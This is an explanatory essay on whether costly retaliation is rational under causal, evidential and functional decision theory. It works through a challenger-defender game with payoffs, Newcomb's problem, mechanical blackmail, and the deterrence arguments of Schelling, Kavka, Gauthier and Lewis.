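# Costly Punishment and Retaliation Under Causal and Functional Decision Theory

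## Why a costly threat is hard to believe

Costly punishment is harm that one party does to another at a loss to itself. Examples include a landlord who spends $5,000 on lawyers to recover $500 of rent and a government that answers a small border raid with a war. The prospect of such punishment can deter wrongdoing. But by the time the punisher has to act, the wrong has already happened and punishing will not undo it, so the punisher just loses more. A would-be wrongdoer who foresees this has good reason to doubt the threat.

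This makes costly punishment a test case for decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers the future effects of its act, so it usually won't punish once a threat has failed. Under functional decision theory, a newer rival, the agent may have reason to punish anyway, because the wrongdoer may have acted on a prediction of what the agent would decide. The disagreement is easiest to follow in a small game with definite numbers.

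### One game, worked backwards

Two agents meet once. The *challenger* moves first and either respects the *defender* or defects, say by taking something that belongs to the defender. If the challenger defects, the defender sees it and then either acquiesces or retaliates. Both agents know all the payoffs:

| What happens | Defender gets | Challenger gets |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger respects | 0 | 0 |
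| Challenger defects, defender acquiesces | −10 | 5 |
| Challenger defects, defender retaliates | −14 | −8 |

The numbers include everything the two agents care about, so the −14 already counts any enjoyment the defender would get from revenge. Nobody else learns what happened, so the defender has no reputation to protect, and nothing later in the encounter makes up for the 4 units the defender loses by retaliating.

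Such a game is usually solved by backward induction, which Slantchev (2008) describes in *Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes. One finds the best choice at the last decision, replaces that decision with the outcome it leads to, and then does the same one step earlier. Here the defender decides last. After a defection, it gets −10 if it acquiesces and −14 if it retaliates, so it acquiesces. The challenger therefore gets 0 by respecting and 5 by defecting, so it defects. The size of the wrong doesn't change this result. If the defection reduced the defender's payoff by 10,000 instead of 10, and retaliating still reduced it by another 4, the defender would still acquiesce and the challenger would still defect.

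The defender would like to announce "I always retaliate" and have the challenger believe it. The pair of strategies "always retaliate" for the defender and "respect" for the challenger is stable in one sense, because it is a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own strategy. The challenger can't gain by switching, since defecting would bring −8. The defender can't gain either, because the challenger respects and the defender never has to carry out its plan to retaliate. The pair "acquiesce" and "defect" is also a Nash equilibrium.

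The game theorist Reinhard Selten argued in 1965 that some Nash equilibria are more reasonable than others. Slantchev reproduces an example from Selten that has the same structure as the game above. Player 1 can settle for a payoff of 2 each or give the move to player 2, who then chooses either 3 for player 1 and 1 for herself, or 0 for both. Player 2 would like to make player 1 settle by threatening to choose 0 for both, but if she actually got the move, she would take the 1.

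Selten's remedy was *subgame perfection*. A subgame is any part of a game that can stand as a game by itself, and a set of strategies is subgame perfect if it forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The game between challenger and defender has two subgames, the whole game and the defender's decision after a defection. In the second, retaliating leaves the defender 4 worse off than acquiescing, which rules out "always retaliate." In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the challenger defects and the defender acquiesces.

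### How much belief deterrence needs

The threat can work even if the challenger isn't sure the defender will retaliate. If the challenger assigns probability *p* to retaliation, defecting has an expected value of 5(1 − *p*) − 8*p* = 5 − 13*p*, while respecting has a value of 0. Defecting is therefore worse than respecting when *p* exceeds 5/13, or about 38%.

Schelling (1980) derived this threshold in general form in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. If the challenger's payoffs are rescaled so that getting away with a challenge is worth 1, respecting is worth 0, and being punished is worth −*X*, then the probability of punishment must be at least 1/(1 + *X*) to deter the challenger. Here *X* is 8/5, which again gives 5/13.

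If the challenger knows that the defender maximizes the payoffs in the table, backward induction gives a zero probability of retaliation. The defender's threats don't change this, because they don't change the payoffs. Without that knowledge, the required 38% chance may not seem high, since many people would put at least that probability on a stranger with a temper hitting back.

### Why giving up options can help

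Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argues that carrying out a costly threat is never in the interest of the person who made it. What can serve his interest is tying his own hands in advance, so that he would have to carry it out, because if the threat deters the other party, he never has to act on it. Schelling later described the purpose as "deterrence ex ante, not revenge ex post." The more certain he is to carry out the threat if it fails, the less likely he is to have to.

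An extra option can hurt a player whose opponent anticipates its choices, though it can't hurt someone choosing alone, who can always ignore it. Suppose the defender could visibly destroy its own ability to acquiesce before the challenger moves. The challenger would then choose between payoffs of 0 and −8, so it would respect. The defender would get 0 instead of −10, which means the ability to acquiesce had lowered its payoff by 10. Strategists call this burning one's bridges, after armies that cut off their own retreat. In *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) works through a crisis in which either side may escalate, and one side's expected payoff rises from −0.2 to 1 if it first removes its own option of backing down.

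A less drastic method is to keep the option but make it expensive. Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he does. Paying more than $16,000 would then be a bad deal for him, so he could show the seller the contract instead of bluffing. The defender could likewise sign a contract to pay a third party 5 units if it ever acquiesces. Acquiescing would then give the defender −15 and retaliating −14, so it would retaliate if challenged. The challenger would therefore respect, and the defender would never have to pay the 5 units.

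Such commitments can be undone, however. Schelling noted that the seller could seek out the third party and pay for the buyer's release from the bet. The defender's contract has the same weakness. After a defection, the third party will receive nothing if the defender retaliates, so it should accept 1 unit to cancel the contract. The defender should be willing to pay, since it would end up with −11 instead of −14. A challenger who foresees this renegotiation will defect. The challenger also has to know about the commitment. Slantchev cites the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets build a machine that retaliates automatically but neglect to tell the Americans. Finally, the commitment has to come first, because no threat can deter a challenger who has already acted or is bound to act.

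A threat may also fail to deter. Schelling distinguished burglars who steal for money, who can be deterred by a sufficient threat, from burglars who steal for fun, who cannot. Let *P* be the share of challengers who will defect whatever the defender does. A defender bound to certain retaliation averages −14*P*, while an unbound defender gets −10 every time, so binding is better as long as *P* is below 5/7, about 71%. If the defender can instead bind itself to a lottery that triggers retaliation just over 5/13 of the time, it still deters everyone who can be deterred and loses less when deterrence fails. Binding is then better for *P* up to 13/15, about 87%. This is Schelling's case for what he called a fractional threat. It depends on the share of undeterrable challengers staying the same whatever the odds of retaliation, an assumption he described as somewhat special.

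### Three theories of choice

All of these methods change the game before the challenger moves. An agent with no bridge to burn and no contract to sign still has to decide what to do after a defection, and here the answer depends on what makes a choice rational in the first place. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare three views, each of which amounts to a different question that an agent might ask itself:

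- Causal decision theory (CDT): which act of mine will cause the best outcome, given what I now know?
- Evidential decision theory (EDT): which act of mine would be the best news, given what I now know?
- Functional decision theory (FDT): which output of my decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, counting every place where someone runs or predicts that procedure?

The three questions have the same answer unless something is linked to an agent's choice but not caused by it.

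The link that matters for FDT is *subjunctive dependence*, which Yudkowsky and Soares explain with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, yet anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure of finding it on the other, because both are computing the same sum. A good enough prediction of an agent's decision depends on that decision in the same way. If the decision procedure had given a different output, the prediction would have been different too. A coincidental match doesn't involve this dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, replacing one with a green model doesn't change the other's color. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT is that the agent has to imagine its own procedure giving an output that it logically cannot give. There is no satisfactory general account of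 how to reason about such impossibilities.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. EDT favors taking only the opaque box, because an agent who does so can expect $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. CDT favors taking both, because the million is already there or not and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. FDT favors taking only the opaque box, because the prediction depends subjunctively on the decision. Causal decision theorists know that one-boxers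 end up richer, but they reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, that the problem rewards irrationality. They can also grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction is made, and still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational.

EDT and FDT agree about Newcomb's problem, but they disagree once the agent already knows how the prediction turned out. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city for $1,000, which the passenger can pay only after arriving. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a CDT agent would gain nothing by paying, and an EDT agent, already knowing it was safe, would see losing $1,000 only as bad news. Neither can honestly promise to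 pay, so the driver leaves both behind. An FDT agent would pay on arrival, so it can make the promise honestly and gets the lift.

The hitchhiker's promise resembles the defender's threat because each concerns a costly later act whose whole value lies in someone else having expected it. They differ in one large respect, which Schelling had already pointed out: someone who makes a promise has to pay if it works, while someone who makes a threat has to pay only if it doesn't. The hitchhiker who pays has already been rescued. The defender who retaliates has already suffered the defection, and now bears the cost of carrying out a threat that failed to prevent it.

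### Punishment that pays for itself

Much of what people call punishment does not raise this puzzle. Schelling kept the word "threat" for an act the speaker would "manifestly prefer not to do" when the time came, and suggested "warning" for one the speaker would want to carry out anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, while one who says he will shoot is, in most cases, making a threat.

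Refusing further trade with a cheat is usually a warning. Suppose that retaliation in the game above means taking one's business elsewhere, and that this prevents 1 unit of further losses, so that after a defection the defender gets −9 by retaliating and still −10 by acquiescing. Backward induction now gives the opposite result: the defender would retaliate, and the challenger, foreseeing a payoff of −8 from defecting, respects. A CDT defender retaliates because doing so causes a better result, an EDT defender because it is better news, and an FDT defender because it both reduces losses and deters defection.

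Punishing can also be in the victim's own interest because of what both sides expect. Myerson (2009) gives a two-round example in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*. In the first round, each player can gain 20 by turning aggressive against a friendly partner. In the second, mutual friendliness brings each player 50, mutual aggression brings each 20, and a player who stays friendly toward an aggressive partner gets 0. If both expect first-round aggression to lead to mutual aggression in the second round, a player who turns aggressive gains 20 but gets 30 less in the second round, so both stay friendly. The victim would have reason to follow through, since meeting expected aggression with aggression brings 20 instead of 0.

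An onlooker often can't tell the two kinds of punishment apart. A firm that drops a dishonest supplier may be accepting a large loss to punish it, or may have found a better supplier, and the onlooker sees only the dropped contract. The three theories disagree about retaliation only when it leaves the punisher worse off after counting all its consequences, as in the original game, where the punisher loses 4 units.

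## What each theory advises after the defection

Suppose the challenger has defected. The defender has lost 10 units and would lose 4 more by retaliating. Yudkowsky and Soares express CDT, EDT and FDT as formulas. Applying them to the defender shows where the advice to retaliate comes from and how much it depends on the challenger.

### Taking the defection as settled

All three formulas tell an agent to choose the act with the highest expected value. They differ over what else the agent should imagine changing when it imagines a different act. The formula for CDT is:

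CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmaxₐ E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)

Here *x* is what the agent has observed, and "Obs = *x*" means that the agent takes the observation as settled. "Act" is what the agent does, *a* is one of the available acts, and *V* is how much the agent values the outcome. E is expected value, the probability-weighted average of *V*, and "argmaxₐ" picks the act with the highest expected value. *P* is the agent's set of probabilities. *G* is a graph of the situation, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it influences.

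The remaining symbol, "do," comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. To evaluate do(Act = *a*), the agent imagines that something outside the situation set its act to *a*. The agent then recalculates everything downstream of the act in *G* and leaves everything else unchanged.

For the defender, *x* is "the challenger has defected." The defender's act can causally affect only the payoff, so the expected value is −14 for retaliating and −10 for acquiescing. A CDT defender therefore acquiesces. The challenger may have predicted the defender's response before moving, but the defender's act cannot change that prediction, so its accuracy makes no difference to a CDT defender.

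The EDT formula drops the "do":

EDT(*P*, *x*) = argmaxₐ E(*V* | Act = *a*, Obs = *x*)

An EDT agent treats its act as evidence about everything correlated with it, so it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, consider a version in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice is no longer evidence about what they contain. The defender has likewise already seen the defection. It expects −14 if it retaliates and −10 if it acquiesces, so EDT, like CDT, advises it to acquiesce.

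EDT and CDT can still disagree after an observation if something valuable remains unknown. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who hears a rumor of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor learns whether the rumor is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. An EDT owner who gets the letter pays, because paying would be evidence that the house has no termites. CDT and FDT owners refuse, because paying does nothing about termites. An EDT defender might likewise retaliate if retaliating were evidence of something good that it hadn't yet observed. In this game, the defection and the reply determine every payoff, so nothing else that affects the payoffs is unknown.

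### Choosing the output of a procedure

The FDT formula is:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmaxₐ E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

FDT appears on both sides of the equation. It is the act the agent chooses on the left, and on the right it is a variable in the agent's model of the world that stands for the output of its decision procedure on input *x*. The agent doesn't need to know this variable's value in advance, and the logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can contain an accurate description of itself. The graph *G* now has to include logical connections as well as causal ones, so that an arrow runs from the procedure's output to any prediction of it.

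The formula differs from CDT's in two ways. First, the agent imagines changing the output of its procedure, whereas a CDT agent imagines changing only its physical act. Second, the formula omits "Obs = *x*". The agent uses the observation only to identify which output it is choosing, here the output for "the challenger has defected," and does not hold the defection itself fixed.

To apply the formula, we need to know how the challenger behaves. Suppose she defects exactly when she predicts that the defender would acquiesce, and that her prediction is right with probability *p* whatever the defender's procedure outputs. If the output is "retaliate," she predicts this correctly with probability *p* and respects the defender, which gets 0. Otherwise she defects, and the defender gets −14. If the output is "acquiesce," she defects with probability *p*, leaving the defender with −10, and mistakenly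 respects it the rest of the time. The two expected values are:

- retaliate: −14(1 − *p*)
- acquiesce: −10*p*

Retaliating is better when 14(1 − *p*) < 10*p*, which means when *p* is greater than 14/24, or about 0.583.

| Accuracy of the challenger's prediction | Value of retaliating | Value of acquiescing | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −7 | −5 | acquiesce |
| 0.55 | −6.3 | −5.5 | acquiesce |
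| 0.70 | −4.2 | −7 | retaliate |
| 0.90 | −1.4 | −9 | retaliate |
| 0.99 | −0.14 | −9.9 | retaliate |

The size of the loss matters here, although it made no difference in backward induction. If the defection costs the defender *L* and retaliating costs a further *c*, the threshold for the accuracy of the challenger's predictions is (*L* + *c*)/(2*L* + *c*). With a loss of 10,000 and a retaliation cost of 4, the predictions need to be only very slightly better than a coin toss. With a loss of 10 and a retaliation cost of 90, they have to be right more than about 91% of the time.

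The calculation assumes that the challenger follows her rule, but a weak prediction might not change what she does. Suppose she initially thinks retaliation and acquiescence are equally likely, and her predictions are 55% accurate. After predicting acquiescence, she would still see a 45% chance of retaliation. That is more than the 38% needed to deter her, so she would respect the defender whatever she predicted. Her predictions affect her choice only when their accuracy exceeds 8/13, or about 62%.

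### Where the disagreement with CDT lies

Under FDT, the value of the defender's reply depends partly on cases in which the challenger never defects. The philosopher Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a version of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, that FDT sometimes bases an act's value *only* on scenarios in which the agent never performs it. This happens in the game when *p* is 1, because the value of retaliating is then 0 and comes entirely from a challenger who never defects. When *p* is 0.9, an FDT defender that meets a defection can infer that the challenger misread it, but it retaliates anyway and gets −14 instead of −10. Whether that can be rational is a separate dispute.

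MacDermott and colleagues show that this advice comes more from FDT's dropping of the observation than from its unusual idea of logical dependence. They call a theory "updateful" if the agent evaluates acts given what it has observed, and "updateless" if the agent evaluates whole decision rules without taking the observation as settled. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an agent following an updateless version of CDT also leaves the $1,000 behind, because its decision rule is an ordinary cause of the prediction. An agent following an updateful version of FDT takes both boxes, even though that theory uses a logical graph.

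By the same reasoning, an updateless CDT defender would retaliate against a challenger who had studied its character before moving, and an updateful FDT defender would acquiesce. The dispute over retaliation is therefore mostly about whether the defender should treat the defection as settled when it chooses. Logical dependence is needed only when the prediction and the decision have no suitable causal link, as when two copies of a program play each other. MacDermott and colleagues find that even an updateless CDT agent defects against its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma, while an FDT agent cooperates.

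The formula above has an FDT agent choose its output for the observation it has actually made. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy, meaning an output for every possible observation. As far as they can tell, the choice between versions matters only in problems with several agents.

The two versions agree in the original game because the defender has a decision to make only after a defection. But suppose the defender could also plunder a challenger who had respected it, gaining 3 units and leaving her with −13. A challenger who predicts perfectly now has reason to respect only if the defender would both spare her for respecting and punish her for defecting. Take a defender that expects itself to plunder after respect and acquiesce after defection. The challenger defects, and the defender gets −10. If the defender changes only its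 output after defection, to retaliation, the challenger still defects because she would do even worse by respecting, and the defender gets −14. If it only gives up plundering, she still defects because she can do so safely. Neither change helps by itself, but making both raises the defender's payoff from −10 to 0. A defender that chooses a whole policy can find that combination, while one that revises a single output at a time may not.

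### Challengers who make no prediction

Most wrongdoers don't study their victims closely. Suppose that only a share *s* of challengers predict the defender, with 90% accuracy, and that the rest defect half the time whatever the defender would do. Against the rest, a policy of retaliation averages −7 and a policy of acquiescence −5. The defender's overall averages are:

- retaliate: −1.4*s* − 7(1 − *s*)
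- acquiesce: −9*s* − 5(1 − *s*)

Retaliating is better when *s* exceeds 2/9.6, or about 0.21. If the challengers who make no prediction always defect, the required share rises to about 0.34.

In all these cases, retaliating turns a loss of 10 into a loss of 14, so it is the better policy only if the prospect of retaliation reduces the chance of defection to less than 10/14 of what it would otherwise be. That means preventing more than two-sevenths of defections, or about 29%. The same threshold applied to a defender who could physically bind itself.

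If no challenger's act depends on the defender's policy, retaliation prevents nothing, and an FDT defender acquiesces as a CDT defender does. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, states more generally that the two theories give the same advice whenever the agent's own act is the only thing that depends on its decision procedure. For example, a defender robbed by someone who picks houses by rolling a die has no more reason to retaliate under FDT than under CDT.

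In a mixed population, retaliation often falls on people whom the policy of retaliating never influenced. If half of all challengers predict the defender's response, for example, five of every six defections against a defender that retaliates will come from the other half. Under FDT, the defender should still retaliate if it can't tell the two groups apart. If it can, FDT can give a different output for each group, and the defender would retaliate only against predictors. Predictors would then have a reason to pose as non-predictors.

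Topper describes FDT as a way to get "costless commitment," but adds that it works better the more accurately the opponent can predict. His example is the hitchhiker in the desert, with a driver who detects lies only 70% of the time. An FDT agent's expected loss is $300,700 if it is disposed to pay and $700,000 if it isn't, so it pays. It would still pay if the driver's accuracy were only slightly above 50%, because the payment is a thousandth of what the ride is worth.

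The agent can make this commitment without signing a contract or removing its option to back down, but it still does worse when the other party misreads it. Against a challenger with 90% accuracy, an FDT defender averages −1.4, while a defender that had visibly destroyed its ability to acquiesce would get 0.

### The published parallel: mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares's case of "mechanical blackmail" has nearly the same structure as retaliation, which they do not discuss as such. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She writes a program that will publish the information unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and once the program is running she can't stop it. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

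Paying corresponds to acquiescing, and refusing corresponds to costly retaliation, since it harms the blackmailer and leaves the victim $999,000 worse off than paying would. With the program already running, CDT and EDT victims pay because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An FDT victim compares the two possible outputs of its decision procedure for the input "I have received a blackmail letter." If the output were "pay," the blackmailer would start the program and the victim would lose $1,000. If it were "refuse," the blackmailer would never start the program, so the FDT victim refuses.

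Yudkowsky and Soares then allow the blackmailer to make mistakes. Suppose she wrongly predicts 0.09% of the time that a victim who would refuse will pay. A policy of refusing then has an expected cost of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900, while a policy of paying has a certain cost of $1,000. An FDT victim therefore still refuses, even after receiving the letter and knowing the blackmailer has made a mistake.

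The break-even error rate is $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.1%. The paper says the victim would pay at an error rate of "0.011%," but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so the same reasoning would favor refusing. The figure appears to be a slip for 0.11%, at which refusing would cost $1,100 on average.

The blackmail victim needs a far more accurate predictor than the defender does. The victim loses 1,000 times as much by refusing as by paying, so a policy of refusal has to prevent more than 99.9% of the blackmail. The defender loses only 1.4 times as much by retaliating as by acquiescing. Outside thought experiments, a predictor who is right 60% or 70% of the time is plausible, but one with an error rate under 0.1% is hard to imagine. FDT therefore gives a more realistic case for retaliating against a serious wrong when retaliation adds fairly little to the loss than for resisting a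 small demand when resistance is ruinous.

### How would the defender know?

All of these calculations depend on how likely the challenger would be to defect if the defender's procedure output "retaliate," and how likely if it output "acquiesce." FDT has no general method for finding these probabilities. Its formula requires a graph that already includes every subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call working out such dependences from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory.

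The information CDT needs is easier to get because causes can be tested. MacDermott and colleagues describe how an experimenter could do this in principle, by randomly assigning acts to agents in the same situation and recording what happens to them. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would assign decision rules instead. For example, one could train some guards to retaliate and others to give way, let thieves observe both, and count the thefts. A similar test for FDT would require randomly assigning the output of a mathematical function everywhere the function is run, which nobody can do. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we can't yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could learn what it needs to know.

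Soares and Levinstein (2017) point out in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT needs a measure of how similar two algorithms are and a way to reason about outputs that a procedure cannot give. The measure matters because any realistic challenger has only a rough mental model of the defender, which is not the same algorithm as the defender's own. Schwarz adds that when an agent supposes its procedure gives a different output for one problem, it's unclear whether the agent may hold fixed the outputs for other problems. A defender considering retaliation against a petty thief would need to know whether it is also supposing that it retaliates against an army.

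Yudkowsky and Soares regard these gaps as technical. They note that people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them and at thinking through what follows. That seems a reasonable answer in clear cases. The challenger's decision plainly depends on what the defender's program outputs if she predicts him by running an exact copy of it, and plainly doesn't if she decides by rolling a die.

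Many real challengers fall in between. MacAskill (2019) observes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a predictor can be accurate without modeling the agent's reasoning. For example, if Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two, the predictor could rely only on where the agent is from. On what MacAskill considers the most natural reading, FDT would treat this as a mere correlation and give the same advice as CDT.

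Under FDT, what the defender should do depends on how the challenger predicts as well as how accurately. Imagine two challengers, each right 90% of the time. One talks to the defender at length and works out how it thinks. The other goes by the defender's accent, having learned that people with that accent rarely fight back. FDT advises retaliating against the first but acquiescing to the second, because deciding differently would not have changed the defender's accent. These verdicts are sensible, but there is a continuous range of challengers between the two, and the advice has to switch somewhere along it. MacAskill objects that no sharp line separates prediction from correlation, so a tiny change in how the challenger forms her guess would reverse what the defender ought to do.

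MacAskill also argues that there may be no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every positive answer and leaves it off every negative one. The calculator runs the same algorithm as an ordinary one if the minus sign has the opposite meaning in that country, and a different algorithm if it has the usual meaning. MacAskill thinks that only our interpretation of the symbols determines which is true. If he is right, whether the challenger ran the defender's algorithm can also be a matter of interpretation.

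A defender may therefore be unsure whether anyone predicted it, for either of two reasons. It may not know what the challenger did. The calculation for mixed populations covers this case if *s* is the defender's probability that it is facing a predictor. With the numbers used there, a defender would retaliate if it put that probability at 30% and acquiesce if it put it at 10%. Or the defender may know exactly what the challenger did but not whether it counts as a prediction in the relevant sense. More evidence about the challenger would not help with that, and FDT currently gives no rule for it.

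MacDermott and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by using an updateless version of EDT, which needs only ordinary statistics about how agents with different decision rules fare. They think it is probably an adequate substitute. A defender using it would compare how often challengers defect against agents who retaliate with how often they defect against agents who don't.

But such statistics can mislead. The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor checks whether the agent has a gene correlated with taking both boxes. The substitute theory favors taking one box, although the choice has no effect on the agent's genes. Similarly, if a gene made people both large and quick to retaliate, and thieves avoided large people, the statistics would make retaliation appear to prevent theft, even though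 deciding to retaliate would not change a defender's size.

The post goes further and argues that FDT gives no answer unless the predictor runs an exact simulation, on the grounds that no one could say whether a change in the algorithm of the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 would also change that of its successor, Opus 4.7. This seems too strong if applied to every imperfect predictor, since the predictions of someone who copies a program and occasionally misreads the result still depend on what the program does. But it fairly describes cases where the challenger has only a loose impression of the defender, as is usual among people.

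### What commitment requires

Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents have no need for binding precommitments. In the game between challenger and defender, a functional reasoner can do without them only under certain conditions:

- Before she moves, the challenger predicts what the defender would do after a defection.
- Her prediction depends on the defender's decision procedure itself. It is not enough for her to rely on a trait, such as an accent, that merely tends to accompany retaliation.
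- A prediction of retaliation changes what she does. It would have no effect on a thief who steals for fun, or on one who would respect the defender anyway.
- Such challengers are accurate enough and common enough for the policy to prevent more than two-sevenths of defections. If every challenger predicts, this requires an accuracy above 0.583. If their accuracy is 0.9 and the rest defect half the time, more than 21% of challengers must predict.
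- The defender can estimate all this well enough to know that the policy is worth having.

If any of the first four conditions fails, FDT advises the defender to acquiesce, and the defender's threat is no more credible than a CDT defender's. The defender would then need a visible way to bind itself, such as a contract or a burned bridge. The conditions also assume that the challenger simply responds to her prediction. If she also uses FDT, she may adopt a policy of defecting whatever she predicts.

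## Is it rational to carry out a threat that has failed?

Suppose all the conditions for retaliating under FDT hold, but the challenger misreads the defender and defects anyway. The defender now gets −14 if it retaliates and −10 if it acquiesces, and nobody else will learn which it chose. Philosophers were arguing about choices like this long before FDT existed, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind. They disagreed about whether a good reason to make a threat is also a reason to carry it out.

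### Kavka's paradox

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Its rival would probably learn of a bluff through leaks or espionage, so the nation must actually intend to retaliate. But if the rival attacked anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might spread enough fallout to destroy the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

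Kavka argues that the nation would be right to form the intention and wrong to act on it. Forming it very likely prevents a catastrophe, at a small risk of leading to a terrible act. This conflicts with a principle most people take for granted, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. We blame a man who resolves to kill his neighbor at the next insult, even if the neighbor never insults him again. Kavka replies that the principle doesn't account for the effects of merely having an intention. People normally form an intention because they want to do the act or want its results, but the nation wants only the effect that having the intention will have on its rival, and it may dread ever having to act on it.

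Kavka also describes a second paradox. A rational and moral leader would see that she ought to form the intention to retaliate, but Kavka thinks she couldn't, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to carry it out. She could pledge to retaliate, but that would only be *trying* to form the intention. A vengeful leader could form it without difficulty. In his later book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka explains that an intention is both the end of one act, forming it, and the beginning of another, carrying it out. We can judge it as part of either act, and in these cases the two judgments conflict.

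Kavka's "toxin puzzle" of 1983 shows the same link between intending and acting in a case with no threat. A rich scholar will put a million dollars in a woman's bank account at midnight if he believes she then intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He is very good at telling what people intend, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks. By morning, drinking would only make her ill, so Kavka thinks it would be irrational. If she knows this at midnight, she can't intend to drink, and she doesn't get the million.

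On this reasoning, a defender who knows it will prefer acquiescing (−10) to retaliating (−14) can't intend to retaliate. A challenger who can read intentions therefore defects, and the defender acquiesces, as in backward induction.

### Gauthier's first answer and Lewis's reply

The philosopher Anthony Kenny avoided the problem by concluding that forming the intention to retaliate is wrong. David Gauthier instead argued in a 1984 paper, *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, that retaliating can be rational. He was interested in situations where an agent does best by intending an act but not by performing it, as MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized*. Gauthier held that if forming the intention has the highest expected value, then both forming it and acting on it are rational.

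If the challenger reads intentions with 90% accuracy, intending to retaliate is worth −1.4 to the defender and intending to acquiesce is worth −9, the same figures as under FDT. On Gauthier's 1984 view, the defender should therefore intend to retaliate, and should retaliate even when the challenger has defected by mistake. He argued that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires.

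Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, argues that forming the intention to retaliate and later retaliating are two separate acts, so one can be right and the other wrong without inconsistency. Gauthier had inferred that the retaliation is rational because the intention is, while his opponents inferred that the intention is irrational because the retaliation is. Lewis rejects both inferences and judges each act separately. He says it is sad that the right act might cause the wrong one.

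Lewis adds that many ordinary threats involve no paradox. For example, a defender that has staked its reputation on a threat may have an ordinary reason to retaliate, which is to protect that reputation. The paradox arises only when retaliating would achieve nothing.

In a footnote, Lewis considers a further argument for Gauthier's side. An intention seems to be some compound of beliefs and desires about one's own future acts. To implant an intention to retaliate, the defender has to implant something that will move it to retaliate, not just say "I shall", and that something would be a desire. Retaliating would then be rational because it would satisfy one of the defender's desires. Lewis answers that it would be rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire doesn't cohere with the defender's other desires. Suppose the defender gives itself a wish for revenge worth 5 units. Counting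 that wish, retaliating is worth −9, which is better than the −10 for not retaliating. Without the wish, retaliating is 4 units worse than not retaliating, and Lewis would say that the act doesn't serve the defender's desires taken as a whole.

Lewis's argument seems to me a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show how the defender can keep its intention. A defender that agrees with Lewis knows it will judge retaliation wrong when the time comes. If it is free to act on that judgment, it will acquiesce, and a challenger who understands this will defect. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, agrees with Lewis about both acts and argues, against Kavka, that even a fully rational agent can form the intention. Lewis described people who stand ready to retaliate as a strange mixture of good and evil, and saw no need for a single verdict on them.

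### Gauthier changes his mind

Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) gave up his defense of threats but kept his defense of promises. He compared two stories about farmers.

In the first, a farmer's crops ripen a week before his neighbor's, and both would gain by harvesting together. Once the neighbor has helped him, helping her in return would only leave the farmer worse off, because he is about to retire to Florida and has no reputation to protect. If he would break his word, the neighbor can foresee it and each harvests alone, so both do better if he can sincerely assure her of his help. Gauthier thinks it is rational for him to keep the assurance, because even after helping he is better off than if he had never given it. By the same test, it is rational for Parfit's hitchhiker to pay $1,000 after being driven to safety.

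In the second story, two farms share a lane to the public road. The neighbor farther along the lane has always helped to maintain the shared part, but now she proposes to stop. She reasons that the nearer farmer needs the lane and will maintain it alone if he has to. He threatens to let it fall apart if she does. If the threat works, she keeps helping, which is his best result. If she stops anyway and he carries out the threat, neither has a usable lane, which is the worst result for both. He would have been better off never making the threat, because he would then be maintaining the lane alone, which he prefers to having no usable lane.

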